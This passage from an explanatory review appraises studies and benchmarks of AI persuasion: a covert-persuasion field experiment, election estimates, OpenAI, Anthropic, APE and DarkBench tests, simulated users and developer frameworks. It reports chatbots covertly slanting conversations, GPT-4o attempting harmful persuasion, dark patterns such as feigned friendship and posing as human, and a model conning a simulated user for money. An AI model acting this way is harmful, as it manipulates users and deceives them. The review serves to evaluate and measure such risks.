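Only 60% of the covert group had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though the researchers had chosen a topic related to work and money and had added features halfway through to encourage such conversations. The other 40% never received the message. The subject came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

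Velez and colleagues estimated how much larger the effect would be among those who were reached. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on them was about

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

Low exposure therefore explains only part of the gap. Timing explains more of it, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately but often measured the covert effect weeks after the last mention.

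| What the estimate covers | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the covert group | 0.034 |
| People who heard the covert argument | 0.068 |
| People who heard it, among those with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| One open conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 |

The third row is less reliable than the others because it covers only people who happened to have a suitable conversation near the end, and they may have been unusual. If it is roughly right, exposure and timing together explain a fourfold difference, and the open conversation was still more than twice as effective. The open conversation also contained more argument, with the chatbot's sentences about basic income typically totaling 212 words, compared with 54 in a covert one.

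More frequent hints did not seem to persuade people more. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for a hint each person would provide. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not change more. A brief remark in a conversation about something else may be too weak to have much effect, even when repeated.

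People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison found that a chatbot is less persuasive if people think it is politically biased. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might therefore lose users and influence.

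The experiment doesn't establish an upper limit on covert influence. Velez and colleagues gave the model only mild instructions, and did not train it to be persuasive or alter the sources it used. A company could also slant answers on many subjects for years. On the other hand, the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views. Covert persuasion on a familiar issue such as abortion would probably be harder, and fewer conversations would offer a chance to attempt it.

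### From one conversation to an election

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into two steps: receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments guarantee that participants receive the message, so they measure only acceptance. The effect on an election depends equally on the size of a conversation's initial effect, the share of voters who have the conversation, and the share of the effect that lasts until they vote.

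Suppose 5% of voters have a persuasive conversation, it moves them by 10 points on average, and a third of that remains a month later on election day. The average shift across all voters is then

0.05 × 10 × 1/3 ≈ 0.17 points.

Real exposure could be lower. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterms, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. Many of those conversations involve no attempt to persuade, and people who bring up politics tend to be the most engaged and the hardest to sway.

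Canvassers did talk to voters, so low exposure can't explain why canvassing had no effect in general elections. Party loyalty and the delay before election day are better explanations. AI may also be a better persuader than a canvasser, as the expert comparison suggests. To test whether that advantage would change votes, researchers would need to randomly assign conversations during a general election and measure people's choices on election day, as Kalla and Broockman did.

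People who agree to take part in survey experiments also differ from those who never would. Velez and colleagues emailed nearly five million voters to get 3,160 participants, about one in 1,600. The estimates for covert and open persuasion may therefore not apply to the general public, whose members may ignore a political chatbot or close the window after its first message. This selection does not explain the gap between the two estimates, since both groups came from the same sample.

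The claim that a conversation with AI changes opinions immediately has held up, with similar results from several research groups, although the effect is much smaller for opinions of American presidential candidates. Personalization also increases persuasion, but less than first claimed, adding about half a point in the largest test. The claim that these changes last has held up only in part, because most of the effect on political opinions disappears within months, though the effect on conspiracy beliefs lasts longer. The claim that covert influence is as strong as open persuasion failed its first large field test, but this conclusion is provisional because it depends on one experiment about one policy. A developer who measures opinions only at the end of a conversation learns how much a model can persuade a willing listener. Estimating its influence in ordinary use also requires data on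 exposure and a later follow-up.

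## Persuasion benchmarks that use stand-ins for people or behavior

Persuasion experiments with real people take time and money, and some topics, such as recruitment to terrorist groups, are too dangerous to test on participants. Persuasion benchmarks, standard tests that score how persuasive a model is, therefore often use stand-ins for part of the experiment. They may use ratings of an argument instead of measuring whether it changed anyone's mind, count persuasion attempts instead of measuring their effect, or use an AI model in place of a person. Each substitution assumes that the stand-in would produce the same result as the full experiment, but researchers have seldom checked this.

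### Opinions before and after reading

In April 2024 Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, an early test of this kind. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it of about 250 words, and rated their support again. The score was the average change in rating. The 56 claims concerned issues on which few people have firm views, such as whether to regulate emotional AI companions. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, were about as persuasive as those by human writers with no special expertise.

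This benchmark is the closest to a full experiment because it measures changes in people's stated opinions, but it tested only single messages. In the 2025 UK experiments described earlier, a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Anthropic also warns that participants may report a change because they think the researchers expect one, or may stay close to their first answer.

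To check for careless answers, Anthropic had people read arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their answers hardly changed. But people hold such facts too firmly for this check to measure how much their answers about unfamiliar policies would change if they were simply asked twice. A control group that rated the same policies twice without reading an argument would have measured that.

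### Ratings of arguments

OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* (2025) describes a test in which people grade arguments written to change someone else's mind. It has five steps:

1. OpenAI collects posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it.
2. It collects persuasive replies that people wrote to those posts.
3. It prompts a model to write its own replies.
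4. Human evaluators read a post with a human or AI reply and grade the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5.
5. From 3,000 evaluations, OpenAI calculates the probability that a random AI reply has a higher grade than a random human reply.

Suppose 30% of human replies get a 2, 40% get a 3 and 30% get a 4, while 20% of AI replies get a 3, 50% get a 4 and 30% get a 5. An AI reply with a 3 beats 30% of human replies, one with a 4 beats 70%, and one with a 5 beats them all. The score is

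0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 71%.

Another 23% of pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half a win would raise the score to 82.5%, so scores are comparable only if researchers treat ties the same way.

GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini scored between about 80% and 90% on OpenAI's test. If grades follow a bell curve, that is a difference of d = 1.2 to 1.8 between AI and human replies. The 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, which covered measured persuasion, found a difference of only 0.02. The comparison is rough because the texts and writers differed, but it suggests that arguments with high grades may not change more minds. On the forum, posters award a "delta" to replies that changed their view. OpenAI's evaluators are onlookers, and the test does not measure whether anyone's view changed.

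Onlookers may be rewarding polish when they judge a debate. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) staged 100 debates between the model Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters, with five raters for each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time. It generally scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but no higher on convincingness, evidence or originality.

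The raters' own opinions tended to move towards the side they named as the winner. This is weak evidence that ratings track persuasion, because the same person supplied both answers, and someone whose view has just shifted will naturally think that side argued better. For a benchmark, the message that one group rates higher should also change more minds in a different group.

Earlier research suggests that people's ratings of messages are a poor guide to which one will persuade more. When Daniel O'Keefe compared pairs of messages in 2018, the higher-rated one was more persuasive only 58% of the time, little better than chance. In 2007 James Dillard, Kirsten Weber and Renata Vail had combined 40 studies and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and how much it affected them. Both results can be true if the people who rate a message highly also tend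 to be the ones it persuades, whichever message they read.

Scores based on measured persuasion look more promising. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) trained models on conversations whose persuasiveness it had validated. In tests with people, a small open model with a reward model for persuasion was at least as persuasive as much larger ones.

### Counts of attempts and dark patterns

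*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models try to persuade, rather than how often they succeed. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) instructs a model to persuade a simulated user of one of 600 statements, which range from harmless facts to calls for mass murder. An AI judge then decides whether each message is a persuasion attempt. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in 59 of 100 clearly harmful cases, but refused every direct request for help with the same acts. The test exposed this gap in GPT-4o's safety training without putting a participant at risk.

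The judge agreed with the majority of three researchers on 84% of messages overall and 77% on clearly harmful topics. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so agreement in ordinary use is probably higher. But the judge's accuracy in grading the strength of GPT-4o's attempts fell from 86% on the coarsest scale to 2% on a scale with 100 levels, where guessing would give 1%. APE can therefore show how often a model tries to persuade, but not how forcefully. It measures whether a model obeys an instruction to persuade, and Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a model with its own aims might instead build trust gradually and covertly.

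In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) counted dark patterns, which are design choices that steer users against their own intentions. They wrote 660 prompts to provoke six kinds of behavior in 14 models, and three AI judges assessed the answers.

| Behavior | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Changing the meaning of a user's text when rewriting it | 79% |
| Encouraging a false sense of friendship | 77% |
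| Producing harmful content | 55% |
| Presenting itself as a person | 35% |
| Favoring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Reinforcing the user's views dishonestly | 13% |

The average rate was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. The prompts were meant to provoke these behaviors, so the figures don't show how often they occur in ordinary use. Not all six behaviors manipulate the user. For example, a model that writes misinformation on request is doing what the user wants. Each model gave one answer to each of about 110 prompts per behavior, so its score for a single behavior has a margin of error of up to nine percentage points, and small differences between models mean little. The Gemini judge also rated its own model family more leniently on product bias than the other judges did.

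DarkBench can show that a chatbot pretends to be a friend, but testing whether this keeps people talking longer would take an experiment with users.

### From opinions to actions

Even a measured change of opinion is only a stand-in for a change in behavior. In 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by d = 0.66 but behavior by only d = 0.36. A change in stated intentions therefore predicts a change in behavior, but a considerably smaller one.

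A change of opinion may not even carry over to related attitudes. Argyle and colleagues found that persuasive messages made some people's political views more moderate, but had weaker and inconsistent effects on their tolerance of political opponents. Google DeepMind's manipulation study and the charity experiment avoided this problem by measuring petitions, investments or donations directly. These are small decisions that researchers arranged, but they are better evidence than a rating on a scale.

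### Simulated users

Two of OpenAI's tests use GPT-4o in place of a person. In MakeMePay, a model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which has an imaginary $100. A version of o3-mini without its safety measures got a payment in 79% of 1,000 conversations, but collected only 9% of the money, or about $11 per payment. In MakeMeSay, the same model tricked GPT-4o into saying a secret codeword 73% of the time. Both tests compare models under identical conditions, but neither provides evidence on how often a person would pay or be fooled.

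The choice of simulated user can also change how the tested model behaves. When Kowal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the simulated user, the tested model, also GPT-4o, refused to persuade on clearly harmful topics 19% of the time instead of 28%. The Google DeepMind study described earlier found more than twice as many manipulative cues with simulated participants as with real ones.

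AI judges have similar problems. In 2024, Anthropic tried using models to score its arguments and found that the scores correlated poorly with human judgments, perhaps because models favored their own writing or agreed too readily. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) identifies another difference, which matters for any test that uses a weaker model as the audience for a debate.

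### Predicting psychology experiments

Language models have done better at predicting the results of survey experiments. In the largest test, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate participants in preregistered experiments on representative American samples. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects and were at least as good as human forecasts. Correlations were low for field experiments and for differences between demographic groups. *Nature* published the study in 2026.

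A high correlation shows that the predictions put effects in roughly the right order, but the predicted sizes can still be wrong. Suppose three messages have true effects of 0, 1 and 2 points, and a simulation predicts 2, 5 and 8. The correlation is 1, yet every prediction is too high, including a predicted effect of 2 points for the message that has none.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes a project by Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou in which language models reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects from published experiments, though the effects were often larger than in people. When the original study found no effect, the models still produced a significant one 68% to 83% of the time. A benchmark with that many false positives would make many useless persuasion techniques look effective.

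The models were worse at reproducing interactions, in which the size of an effect depends on another variable. Cui and colleagues reported that models reproduced 46% to 63% of them. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects from media research, but only 6 of 22 interactions. Personalized persuasion depends on an interaction, since a message must work better on one kind of person than on another. Simulated users are therefore least reliable for studying personalized persuasion, which is one of the things developers most want to understand.

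Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used large language models to predict the results of 276 field experiments from the economics literature and report 78% accuracy (*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*). The models had more difficulty with experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. How impressive 78% is depends on how many of the experiments found a positive effect. If 70% had, for example, predicting a positive effect every time would have been 70% accurate.

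Other work questions whether models resemble people closely enough to stand in for them. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made small changes to the wording of questions that greatly changed their meaning. The models' answers then diverged from people's, even for CENTAUR, a model trained specifically on data from psychology experiments. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that a simulation can produce realistic answers on average and still respond wrongly to the one change that an experiment is testing.

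Jackson, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behavioral Science*, are more optimistic. They note that a simulated interview costs pennies and think such predictions could help researchers choose which experiments to run on people. But they too want tests on data the model has not seen, and they doubt that simulated answers vary as much as human ones.

### Findings that exist only in the literature

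Language models learn from published research, including findings that later failed to replicate. A simulated participant may therefore show an effect because many papers describe it, even if real people don't show it. Checking simulated results against published findings cannot reveal this problem, because both would contain the same error.

Suppose half of all published findings are real, roughly the replication rate in the SCORE project, and a simulation reproduces 76% of them, as in the study of media research. If it reproduces real and false findings equally often, a successful simulation leaves the probability that a finding is real at 50%. In the best case, it reproduces every real finding and 52% of the false ones. The probability is then

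0.5 / 0.76 ≈ 66%.

Even in this case, a third of the findings that the simulation confirmed would be false. To learn how well the simulation separates true findings from false ones, researchers would have to test it on findings that failed to replicate.

In 2024 Peter Park, Philipp Schoenegger and Chongyang Zhu gave GPT-3.5 fourteen studies from Many Labs 2. They could analyze only eight, because in the others the model gave almost the same answer every time. It matched three of the eight original results and three of the eight replication results. Eight studies are too few to show whether the model follows the original results or the replications more closely, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date. No larger test with current models appears to exist.

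Hewitt and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on unpublished experiments, which it could not have memorized, and found a similarly high correlation. This is the best evidence that GPT-4 was not just reproducing results from its training data. But a model can predict well on average across many survey experiments and still be wrong about particular famous effects.

Message framing would be a good test of the simulated users in persuasion benchmarks. Loss wording barely changed people's attitudes or intentions in the 84-country experiment described earlier, so simulated users that responded strongly to the same messages would be reproducing a popular theory instead of people's behavior.

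### How developers use the results

OpenAI once used stand-ins to assign risk levels. After the tests described above, it rated o3-mini a medium persuasion risk, below its high-risk threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its process for tracking severe risks (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). To qualify for tracking, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal.

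OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union, again lists harmful manipulation as a risk. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, sets no capability levels for it, and prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The reasons Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* concern cyberattacks, not persuasion.

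The manipulation threshold described earlier remains in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), where it is still exploratory. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the threshold in September of that year and told Axios that its new tests included human participants. Google expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly and society to have some defenses, so it does not recommend the most costly security measures.

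Rating arguments, counting cues and monitoring for influence campaigns cannot replace experiments with people. Ratings and cue counts cannot show whether a model has reached Google's threshold. OpenAI's monitoring could detect real campaigns, but only after they had begun, and without a comparison group it could not show how many people's minds the campaigns had changed.

### Standards in the research itself

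Many studies of people using AI have the same weaknesses that led to psychology's replication failures. Collins (2025), in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, describes reading hundreds of experiments, mainly on how AI affects people's decisions. Few were preregistered, many were too small, and fewer than 10% had openly available data. Most authors did not answer requests for materials. Major conferences such as CHI and NeurIPS encouraged authors to share data or code but did not require it. This is one reader's impression, not a systematic survey, but several of the annotation experiments described earlier had only nine or ten people per group.

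The large persuasion experiments meet a higher standard. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 25,982 Americans, and the comparison of AI models by Chen and colleagues was similarly large. Anthropic released the claims, arguments and scores from its 2024 test.

Benchmarks that use AI judges are easy to repeat, and the materials for APE and DarkBench are public. But repeating a benchmark with the same judge also repeats any errors the judge makes. A more useful replication would keep the procedure, test current models, and check a sample of the results against human judgments. Developers should also run each prompt several times, because a single answer doesn't show how much a model's answers vary.

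### What each design can support

| Design | Reasonable use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions before and after, with a control group | Measuring immediate persuasion | Whether the change lasts or affects behavior |
| Ratings of arguments | Comparing how convincing arguments seem | Which argument changes more minds |
| Counts of attempts or dark patterns | Finding unsafe behavior and checking whether training reduced it | Whether the behavior affects anyone |
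| Simulated users | Finding failures and choosing what to test on people | The size of an effect, and who is susceptible |

Researchers disagree about whether ratings predict persuasion. A person's rating of a message is related to how much it persuades that person, but ratings do little to identify the more persuasive of two messages. Researchers also disagree about simulated participants, which have done well with survey experiments but inflate effects and often produce false positives. Developers can use either method to decide what to test next, but should not treat a low score as evidence that a model cannot persuade people.
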